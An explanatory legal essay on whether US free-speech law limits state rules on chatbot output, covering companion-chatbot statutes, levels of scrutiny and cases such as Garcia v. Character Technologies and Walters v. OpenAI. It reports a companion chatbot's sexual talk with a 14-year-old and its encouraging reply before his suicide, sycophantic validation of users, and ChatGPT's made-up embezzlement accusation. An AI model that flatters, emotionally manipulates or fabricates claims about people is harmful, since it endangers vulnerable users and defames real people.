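# How free speech and religious liberty law limits government rules on what chatbots may say

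## Background: the new rules for chatbots and the tests courts apply

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in text or voice, and since 2025 many American states have passed laws regulating those conversations. Some of the laws forbid a chatbot to act as a therapist. Others forbid it to flatter a child, or require it to remind users that it is a machine. A *behavioral mandate* is a legal rule on what a chatbot must or must not say or do in conversation. Because conversation is mostly speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech, these mandates raise the question of whether a state may forbid a chatbot to comfort, agree with or counsel a user.

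The answer depends on the wording of the rule, the test a court applies, and whether *chatbot output* (the text or voice a chatbot produces in reply to a user) counts as anybody's speech. Some developers and users may also invoke religious liberty law to claim an exemption from a rule that conflicts with their faith.

### How a chatbot produces its output

Lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, speaks through a chatbot, and much of the disagreement concerns where people make choices in the process. The earliest choices come in training. A developer such as OpenAI takes an enormous body of text that people wrote and adjusts the internal numbers of a program, the model, until it predicts well which word comes next. The developer then trains the model further on sample conversations and on scores that human raters or other AI systems give its replies, which pushes it toward useful, polite or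 cautious answers. Raters tend to score agreeable answers highly, which is one known source of *sycophancy*. Researchers use that word for excessive *validation*, which here means agreeing with or affirming a user's beliefs, feelings or plans.

The company that offers the chatbot to the public, which may not be the company that trained the model, adds standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and the user normally never sees. These might give the chatbot a name and a flirtatious personality, or tell it to decline medical questions. The company may also install filters that block some replies. When the user types a prompt, the model uses the instructions, the conversation so far and the prompt to calculate how likely each possible next word is. It picks one partly at random and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Nobody at the company writes the reply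 or reads it beforehand, and the same prompt can produce different replies.

State laws mostly put the duty on the company that offers the chatbot, which the statutes usually call the *operator*. The operator is responsible regardless of which model the chatbot uses, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a survey by two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen. An operator that uses another firm's model is therefore responsible for output that it shaped only through its instructions and filters.

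### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots as of September 1, 2026. A *companion chatbot* is, roughly, a chatbot built to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, though statutes define it differently. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

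Sources from June 2026 put the number of states with companion-chatbot laws at eleven or twelve. Eichen and Leong listed eleven, with a bill in Hawaii awaiting the governor's signature. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave a total of twelve but named the same eleven and described Hawaii's bill as pending. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure of fourteen states that had passed companion-chatbot "or similar" laws in the first half of 2026 alone. Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in eight of those states, and Democrats did in the other six. Legislators have proposed many more laws. In November, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, showed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

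Most of the provisions that govern conversation fall into four kinds, and one statute often holds several of them.

Bans on AI therapy regulate the content of conversations more than the other new rules do. The leading example is Illinois's act of 2025, which bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. Tobey and colleagues found at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, but several are much narrower than a ban. According to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. The difference matters in court because Tennessee's law covers a false claim about credentials, while Illinois's covers *therapy-like behavior*, meaning conversation that aims to comfort, counsel or treat a person in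 psychological distress.

Bans on manipulation or validation are newer. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the broadest on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to users under 18. One is any design feature that generates outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others cover output that the chatbot frames as its own opinion, uninvited questions about the user's emotions, and the use of personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. The attorney general may seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

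Two parts of New York's statute will matter to a court. First, it prohibits "design features" but defines most of them by the words the chatbot produces, so the state can call it a product rule and an operator can call it a speech rule. Second, an operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so an adult who declines the age check gets the restricted chatbot. The law also reaches beyond companion apps to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, with exceptions for customer service and similar narrow tools. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior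 with kids*, 2026).

The most common substantive rules limit sexual or self-harm content for minors. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from suggesting or engaging in sexually explicit content. It also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. New Hampshire has made it child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage sexually explicit conduct, drug use, self-harm or violence, as ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reports.

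Required statements are the mildest kind of rule, and all twelve states have them. New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during it, that they are talking to an AI. *Compelled speech* is the legal term for a statement that the government requires a private party to make.

Some new duties fit none of the four. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. A time limit applies whatever the conversation is about, so it is in a different legal position from a ban on flattery.

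Besides free speech law, these statutes face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order listed child safety among the subjects federal officials should leave to the states, and Brennen suspects this helped steer legislators toward that subject.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

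The First Amendment restrains Congress by its own terms and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but it does not restrain companies. If OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse a request for reassurance, the user has no First Amendment claim against OpenAI, however arbitrary the refusal. Nor does a developer have one against an app store that rejects its companion chatbot. Constitutional questions arise when a legislature, an attorney general or a court applying state law tells a company what its chatbot may say.

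A government also has more freedom to set terms for the chatbots it buys than to regulate chatbots by law. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

All of this is American law. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and European courts will not test that ban against the First Amendment.

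### Content, viewpoint and the levels of scrutiny

Courts call a speech law *content-based* if it applies to speech because of its subject or message, as a ban on chatbot conversations about suicide would. According to *Free Speech*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the office that advises Congress on legal questions, a law is also content-based if the government's purpose was to suppress or encourage a particular message.

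A *viewpoint-based* law is a content-based law that favors one side of a question over another, such as a rule that let a chatbot argue against divorce but not for it. Courts distrust this kind of content-based law most. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counselor's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier description of viewpoint discrimination as an "egregious" form of content regulation that governments must nearly always avoid. The Court has sometimes struck down viewpoint-based laws without applying the usual test.

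A *content-neutral* law regulates something other than the message, such as the hour, the volume or the length of a conversation. California's time limits for minors look content-neutral on their face, but an operator might argue that the limits single out companion chatbots because of the kind of talk they offer.

Each sort of law leads to its own test, or *level of scrutiny*:

| Test | Laws that trigger it | What the state must show | Usual result |
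|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based and viewpoint-based laws | The rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest | Most rules fail |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech; many limits on commercial advertising | The rule advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary | Mixed |
| Rational-basis review | Laws on conduct that touch speech only incidentally | The rule bears a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim | Most rules stand |

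Both of the stricter tests require a rule to be "narrowly tailored," but the phrase means something different in each. Under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press*, the state must use the least restrictive means of serving its aim. If a warning would protect users nearly as well as a ban, the ban fails. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state may choose a rule somewhat broader than the minimum, as long as people keep ample other ways to communicate.

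The choice of test often decides the case because the tests differ in how strict they are. In *Chiles*, the trial court and the federal appeals court classed Colorado's law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. They applied the lenient rational-basis test, and the state won. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, holding that the law, as applied to a counselor who only talked with clients, regulated speech based on viewpoint.

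Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but wrote separately. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* reports that she faulted the dissent for "collapsing" the distinction between viewpoint-based and content-based laws. The distinction matters for chatbots because a ban on all AI therapy depends on what the conversation is about, which probably makes it content-based, but it does not obviously favor one viewpoint.

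### Speech outside the usual protection

A state can avoid strict scrutiny if the speech it regulates falls into one of what the Court calls the "few historic and traditional categories of expression". *Chiles* names fraud, defamation and "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke an immediate fight. Earlier decisions add incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, obscenity, child sexual abuse material and speech integral to a crime. Even within these categories, the state must act evenhandedly, as the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) notes. For example, it may not punish only the frauds that favor one political party.

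The Court has been reluctant to add to the list. In *Chiles*, Colorado in effect asked it to recognize a category for substandard care, and the justices refused. Nor is there a general exception for speech to minors. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because no tradition of keeping violent stories from children supported it. The Court has, however, long let states bar minors from some sexual material that adults may see. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

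These categories fit some of the four kinds of chatbot law better than others. A chatbot's false claim to hold a therapist's license comes close to fraud. Limits on sexually explicit output to children are backed by a tradition of such restrictions, which *Brown* found missing for violent content. Flattery and comfort belong to none of the categories.

### Attacking a whole law or one use of it

One of the two kinds of suit a company can bring against a statute is a *facial challenge*, which asks the court to strike down the law, or a provision of it, for everyone. To win, the company has the difficult task of showing that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida's and Texas's social media laws because the lower courts had not examined the full range of what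 the laws covered.

In an *as-applied challenge*, a company asks only that the state not enforce the law against the company's own speech. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counselor, brought this kind of challenge. She did not dispute that the statute had many valid uses, including against "aversive" physical treatments, and objected only to its application to talk therapy. The ruling therefore left the ban on physical methods in place. Chiles could sue before being penalized because she showed a credible threat of enforcement. Colorado had declined to promise not to enforce the law against her.

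The Court added that a state cannot avoid close review by showing that its law mostly regulates conduct, because the question is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand. This favors chatbot companies because, if chatbot output is speech, an operator whose product only exchanges text with users can easily argue that the law regulates speech in its case.

The New York act has a severability clause, under which a ruling that one part is invalid leaves the rest in force. A court could therefore strike down the ban on flattery and leave the ban on encouraging suicide in place.

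### The tests applied to an invented rule

Suppose a state enacts this rule: *An operator may not let a companion chatbot express approval of a user's decision to cut off contact with a family member.* The sponsors have heard from parents whose adult children stopped calling after months of talking to a chatbot that always took the children's side.

*First Amendment 101* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's guide to analyzing legislation, sets out three questions to ask in order: whether the government is regulating speech at all, what kind of speech it is regulating, and on what basis. On the first question, the state would argue that it is regulating a defective product rather than speech. We assume for now that the state loses that argument, and that the chatbot's output is the operator's protected speech or that users have a right to receive it.

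The state has little basis for arguing that this kind of speech gets less protection. Telling a user "you were right to stop calling her" is not fraud, defamation or incitement to crime. It is also not advertising, so the more lenient test for commercial speech does not apply.

The rule would very probably fail in court. Its main weakness is that it is viewpoint-based, since it lets a chatbot urge a user to call home but not endorse the user's decision to stop. A court might strike it down for that reason alone. If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the state would need to show that chatbots' approval causes estrangement, because lonely or mistreated people may seek out both chatbots and distance from their families. The state would also have to explain why a notice to users or a rule limited to minors would not be enough. Another problem is that the rule would bar a chatbot from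 supporting a woman who leaves a violent father.

Changing the rule's wording can change which test applies. If the state banned companion chatbots from discussing family estrangement at all, the rule would be less vulnerable to a charge of viewpoint discrimination, but it would restrict more speech and would still face strict scrutiny because it is content-based. A requirement that every conversation pause for ten minutes after two hours would be content-neutral, so it would face intermediate scrutiny, and the state would have a real chance of defending it. A ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be licensed family therapists would be easier to defend than any of these rules because it is close to traditional fraud law.

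The outcome can also depend on whether a suit challenges the whole rule or only its enforcement against one company. A swindler might run a companion chatbot that praises elderly users for cutting off their children and then asks for money. The state could lawfully apply the original rule to that operator, because the chatbot's output is part of a fraud. Because of such operators, a judge might decline to strike down the rule for everyone but still order the state not to enforce it against an ordinary companion app.

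## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whose speech is a chatbot's output?

The analysis of the invented rule on family estrangement assumed that a chatbot's output is the operator's protected speech, or that users have a right to receive it. American courts have not settled whether that is right. If it is wrong, a legislature may regulate chatbot output about as freely as it regulates ordinary consumer products, without having to satisfy strict scrutiny. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, was one of the first to face the question, in a suit that a mother brought after her son's suicide.

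### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys chatbot

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character A.I. in April 2023. The app offers companion chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or roles such as a teacher, and it was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. The case never reached trial, so the account of what happened to him comes from his mother's complaint, which Conway had to take as true when she ruled. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), her order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes the complaint.

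Sewell talked mostly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it. He withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team, and did worse in school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right then. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

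His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Shazeer and De Freitas had earlier built a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

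A private suit like this one raises a First Amendment question because a court that awards damages is applying state law, and damages can silence a speaker just as a fine can. For decades courts have refused on that ground to make broadcasters, game makers and musicians pay for the effect of their work on an audience. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE 2025), which defends free speech in court, cited several such cases in a brief supporting the company. In one, from 1979, a federal judge in Florida refused to hold television networks liable to a boy who said that televised violence had addicted him and led him to imitate it.

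### What Conway decided

Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that its users had a right to receive the Daenerys lines and that this right barred all of Garcia's claims. It did not claim the lines as its own speech. This puzzled Goldman, who wondered in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* what First Amendment role remained for a company that was neither the listener nor, by its own account, the publisher. One likely motive is that claiming the lines would make them harder to disown before a jury.

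One half of the order of May 21, 2025 concerns whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Courts normally let people assert only their own rights, but they make an exception when a litigant has a close relationship with the person who holds the right and something hinders that person from suing. They apply these conditions loosely to sellers who assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the vendor's own right to equal treatment was not at stake. Conway thought Character Technologies was in the vendor's position because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could distribute, so it could assert its users' right to receive speech.

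Character Technologies still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive, but it failed to do so. Its lawyers argued that talking to a Character is like talking to a figure in a video game or to another person on social media, and that the Supreme Court has protected both. Conway answered that the company had to explain how chatbots resemble those media in the respects that earned them protection. In *Brown*, the violent video games case, the Court had pointed to the way games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. In *Moody*, it had reasoned that a platform expresses something when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Conway wrote that the company's lawyers never explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that produces a chatbot's replies.) She was "not prepared" to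 hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case.

Conway did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection. She relied on an earlier Florida decision in which a judge had declined to dismiss allegations early in a case while the law was unsettled, and Goldman pointed to her qualifier "at this stage". Some critics thought even this went too far. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, described the result as unfortunate and the ruling as off the mark.

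Conway let most of the claims proceed but found that Garcia had not made out a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the product liability claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions in it. That distinction later became central to Florida's suit against OpenAI.

Character Technologies then asked Conway to let the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, consider the speech question immediately. FIRE supported the request and warned that early rulings about a new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision interpreting Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hundreds of courts later adopted that interpretation. Conway denied the request, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported. The case settled in January 2026,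 so no appeals court has reviewed her ruling on the speech question, as Dobson Santiago notes in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026). A trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers can cite it, and Minnesota's lawyers did so within months of the settlement.

### The developer as speaker

No court would let a state forbid newspapers to criticize the governor. FIRE and EFF both warned that states could impose bans like this on chatbots if chatbot output is not protected speech. One test of each competing account of whose speech a chatbot produces is who, if anyone, could get such a ban struck down.

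One account is that the developer speaks through the chatbot, because people choose how to train and instruct the model. EFF, which filed a brief in the case with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a company that has its raters reward replies in line with the scientific consensus on climate change. A rival that told its raters to do the opposite would get a chatbot that gave opposite answers, and the difference would come from a human decision on a matter of public debate.

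FIRE compares these decisions to those in *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston. The Supreme Court held that the organizers expressed themselves through their choice of marchers, and that the state could not make them include a group they did not want. A developer's choice of training material and feedback affects what the chatbot says in much the same way.

*Brown* also helps the developer. California had argued that video games deserve less protection because the player takes part in the violence, and the Court replied that interactive storytelling was nothing new. Sewell's conversations with the Daenerys chatbot had characters, dialogue and a plot of sorts, which are literary devices the Court listed. FIRE points out that nobody would doubt that the First Amendment protects choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction based on *Game of Thrones*, or a conversation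 with an actor dressed as Daenerys.

The distance between the company's choices and any particular sentence weakens the account. The writers of a video game wrote the lines that the player hears, even if they could not foresee the order. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved "please do my sweet king". The company made replies of that general kind likely, which is closer to training actors than to writing their lines. Defenders of the account can answer that an actor is a person with opinions of her own, whereas a model has no competing claim to the words.

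They can also cite *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which a federal judge in Illinois held in April 2025 that the First Amendment applied to algorithms in video games because humans had developed them and they "generated words and images its human creators intended". A chatbot company can honestly say that humans developed its chatbot, but often cannot say that it intended the chatbot's words.

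Under the developer account, the strength of a company's claim against the governor law depends on what the company has done. An operator that tells its chatbot to play a satirist and mock politicians of every party resembles a newspaper with a cartoonist, and it would win. A company that has trained its chatbot to stay out of politics has a weaker claim, since the state would say that the law forbids only what the company avoids anyway. The company could reply that choosing silence differs from being ordered to be silent, and a court would probably agree. The hardest case is a small operator that licenses another firm's model and adds a few lines of instructions about restaurant bookings, because if that chatbot disparages the governor, it is hard to find anything the operator wanted to express.

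### No speaker at all

Garcia's side argued that nobody was speaking. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data. Garcia's lawyers relied on *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 flag-burning case, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the person who burned the flag had meant to convey a particular message. They argued that language models have no intentions in the human sense, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

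The company had a good answer on intent. Courts ask about it when someone claims that an act, such as burning a flag, is speech, but not when the case is about words. A poem whose author had no clear message in mind is still speech. Conway agreed that the intent test is for cases about conduct, but she thought words must also be expressive. To decide whether a chatbot's words are expressive, she turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody*.

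Barrett had joined the majority in that case but added some doubts about AI. She gave the example of a platform whose staff decide to exclude posts that support a certain position and write an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects the use of that algorithm because it merely carries out their decision. But if the platform instead tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves a language model to work out what that means, Barrett left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the work of that AI tool.

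FIRE objected that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts not before the Court, and said only that the result "might" differ. It also denied that anyone really leaves the decisions to a model, because the developer has already taught it what to treat as hateful. The first objection is right about precedent, since lower courts do not have to follow a lone concurrence. The second shows that people make choices but not how specific those choices must be, which was Barrett's question.

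Garcia's lawyers also had an odder precedent, *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), which midwesterncitizen recounts in *When Chatbots Talk*. The owners of Blackie the Talking Cat, who exhibited him for donations, objected when Augusta, Georgia, required them to have a business license. The Eleventh Circuit would not hear a claim that the city had infringed the cat's freedom of speech, because Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights and, the judges added, could in any case clearly speak for himself. Conway cited the case in a footnote for the point that a chatbot has no constitutional rights. FIRE replied that nobody had said it did, and that the rights at issue belong to the developer and the user.

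One argument for the no-speaker position is that people have freedom of speech because they hold views, take part in politics and must answer for what they say. When a chatbot tells one user that a policy is wise and another that it is foolish, no one holds either view or has to defend it. American courts similarly limit copyright to works with a human author. The position doesn't depend on a comparison to cats or on any theory of what goes on inside a model.

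The governor law shows a drawback of this position. If the output is nobody's speech, the state is regulating a machine, and its law faces only rational-basis review. The state could defend the law by saying it wants to spare voters from automated errors about public officials. FIRE gave the further examples of a government ordering AI systems to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers to students, and of incumbents forbidding AI to write campaign material for their challengers.

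In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court applied the rule that a state must act evenhandedly even toward speech it may ban. A judge could extend that rule to things that are not speech. A law that bars chatbots from criticizing the governor would then be invalid because its purpose is to suppress criticism, and the court would not have to decide whether chatbots have speech rights. But the rule would only reach laws that take sides. A state that forbade chatbots to discuss any state politician could still defend the ban as a rule about machines, and many voters would lose a source of information just before an election.

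### The user's right to receive

Character Technologies' argument in court starts from the rights of the person who reads the output. For half a century the Supreme Court has recognized a *right to receive*, which belongs to the listener or reader rather than the speaker. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal statute under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The senders were foreign governments, whose own claim to First Amendment rights was doubtful. The Court still struck down the statute, and Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the addressees did not need to rely on the senders' rights because they were asserting their own.

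The other main precedent is *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, and consumers sued. The Court held that a buyer's interest in prices may be as keen as anyone's interest in the day's political debates, and it struck down the ban even though the pharmacists' motive was purely commercial.

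Dobson Santiago argues from the two cases that a listener can have a free speech claim even when the speaker has none, as with a language model. On this approach, a court looks at whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, which it can judge from the output without a theory of the machine. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, three scholars of law and computing, defended protection on similar grounds in 2023. The approach is also more stable than one based on how much a model resembles a human speaker, which would make courts reconsider the question with each new generation of models.

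But human beings wrote both the propaganda and the price lists in these cases. Under *Lamont*, the speaker need not have rights, but the case does not show that people can have a right to receive speech that had no speaker. People also learn from things that nobody said. A botanist can learn about a past drought from tree rings, but a rule against felling trees does not violate the botanist's freedom of speech.

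The best reply is that a chatbot's sentences, unlike tree rings, make claims in a human language, drawn from a large body of human writing, and the user can believe them, quote them or argue with them. The First Amendment protects readers when they do these things. The reply seems persuasive for most of what people ask chatbots about, such as history, medicine or politics. It is less obvious what idea a user receives from a string of endearments, but the Court has long protected entertainment and fiction without asking what idea they contain.

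The governor law is easier to challenge under the right to receive information than under any other account. A resident who wanted to ask a chatbot about the governor's record could sue, and the state would have a weaker case than the post office had in *Lamont*, where the addressee could still get the pamphlet by requesting it. The resident's claim would not depend on who trained the model, whether the operator cared about politics, or whether anyone expected the reply.

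The right to receive speech is harder to apply in *Garcia* itself, because Character Technologies invoked its users' rights against the estate of one of those users. Conway's comparison with the beer vendor assumes that buyer and seller have the same interests, which is not true when the product has harmed the buyer. Sewell was also a child, and some of what he received was sexual, the kind of material that states have the most power to keep from minors.

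### Would the right to receive swallow consumer protection?

Even fraudulent speech has listeners. If a rule on chatbot output faced heightened scrutiny simply because some user wanted the output, a company whose whole product consists of words could resist almost any regulation. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, calls the general tendency to use free speech law against regulation the "Lochner problem", after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The case's name has since come to stand for judges using the Constitution to undo economic regulation.

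*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) worries Garcia's side. Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribes, which drug companies wanted so they could target their sales pitches. The Supreme Court treated the law as a restriction on speech and struck it down. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School has asked whether firms can escape regulation in general by presenting their products as First Amendment activity. Dobson Santiago, who favors the listener approach, concedes that without some limit Garcia would lose, and so would every plaintiff after her.

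A court that treats output as speech has decided only that the First Amendment applies, not who wins. Fraud remains outside the usual protection, and a professional who gives bad advice can still face a malpractice suit. The listener's interest also limits that protection. *Virginia Pharmacy* left states free to forbid false or misleading advertising, since a buyer who wants to know prices gains nothing from false ones. On that reasoning, the right to receive speech does not cover a chatbot's false claim, made to win a user's trust, that it is a licensed psychologist.

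Dobson Santiago also argues that the way a system works is not speech. On this view, a claim that a company released its chatbot without age checks or safeguards is about design, and the First Amendment does not apply to it. The essay's example is *A.M. v. Omegle.com* (2022), in which a federal court in Oregon let a suit proceed against a website that paired strangers at random for conversation, including minors with adults. The alleged defect was in the pairing, and it existed before anyone typed a message. The ruling interpreted Section 230 rather than the First Amendment, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

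The line is clear for a matching algorithm or a lawnmower. Dobson Santiago admits that it is much less clear for a chatbot, because a system built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative talk is defective *in what it says*. The reply therefore handles false credentials and missing age checks well but leaves the new bans on flattery and emotional manipulation in doubt, which is a real drawback of the listener approach. The governor law suggests that the alternative, letting legislatures regulate output without any First Amendment review, would be worse. Judges who apply scrutiny can still uphold a careful consumer rule, but they have little basis for stopping censorship once they decide that no speech is involved.

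### The user as speaker

Sometimes the output is the user's own expression. A person might ask for a limerick about the governor and the state's potholes, reject two versions, change a rhyme and post the result. That person has used the chatbot roughly as earlier satirists used a rhyming dictionary. FIRE calls the output a collaboration in which the user's requests guide the model, and EFF likewise says the output reflects the user's instructions.

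FIRE also cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) as an implicit finding that AI output is speech. In that case, a federal judge in California blocked a state law against deceptive AI-generated election material. The case may show less than FIRE claims, because the law applied to people who distributed the material, and a person who chooses to publish something is speaking, whatever tool made it.

How much of a chatbot's reply is the user's own expression varies from one conversation to the next. Character A.I. users can create Characters by supplying a name, a description and a definition, and can adopt personas for themselves. Sewell used several personas and wrote his half of the scenes. But the complaint alleged that even the Characters users create depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. It would also be strange to treat the chatbot's last message to Sewell as his own expression,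 since he was asking it a question.

The user account therefore gives uneven protection against the governor law. It covers the author of the limerick and a campaign volunteer who has a chatbot draft a leaflet against the governor's budget. It does not obviously cover criticism that a chatbot offers unprompted to someone who asked when the state fair opens. If this were the only ground of protection, a legislature could redraft its law to forbid only unrequested criticism. The right to receive also covers unrequested criticism, because a reader's interest in a remark does not depend on having asked for it.

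The view that a chatbot's output is the user's speech can also work against the companies. When people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, an online supporter of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said that criticizing Grok was like "blaming a pen", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The comparison shifts the blame to the user, but it also implies that the output is the user's speech and not the company's, since a pen's maker is not the author of what people write with it.

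### Walters v. OpenAI

In defamation suits, it is the plaintiff who needs a chatbot's output to count as a statement. A Georgia state court decided one such suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, on May 19, 2025, two days before Conway's order. ChatGPT had produced a made-up account that named Mark Walters, a radio host, as an embezzler. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds: the output carried no defamatory meaning, Walters could show neither negligence nor actual malice, and he had no damages to recover. Actual malice means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court requires public figures to prove it because the First Amendment leaves some room for honest mistakes.

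Cason thus judged OpenAI by rules written for publishers, and Dobson Santiago infers that she in effect treated the output as capable of defaming someone. FIRE goes further, arguing that defamation requires a false statement of fact, so output that is not speech can never defame. This is awkward for those who expect the no-speaker position to help victims, because a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime would have to give up a defamation claim and try product liability instead.

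*Walters* is a weak precedent. OpenAI won under defamation law, and a court can assume for the sake of argument that something counts as a statement, so the judge did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The ruling does show that courts can resolve some claims about what a chatbot said under ordinary law without first deciding who was speaking. The judge assessed fault by looking at OpenAI's conduct, which fits most naturally with the idea that the developer is responsible for the words.

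### xAI's suit against Minnesota

In a 2026 suit over AI-generated images, Minnesota has argued that an AI company has no speech interest in what its product creates. The state's law on "nudify" tools, which the governor signed on May 7 after only one legislator voted against it, bars companies from letting users generate realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person's body that the original photo did not show. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation.

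xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits pictures, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and called it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. The definition of intimate parts includes the groin, the inner thigh and the breast of any human being, so the company says that it reaches shirtless men, swimwear and satire. According to Gizmodo, one of its examples was an AI-generated picture of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers. If xAI reads the law correctly, then, the state has forbidden some mockery of governors by accident.

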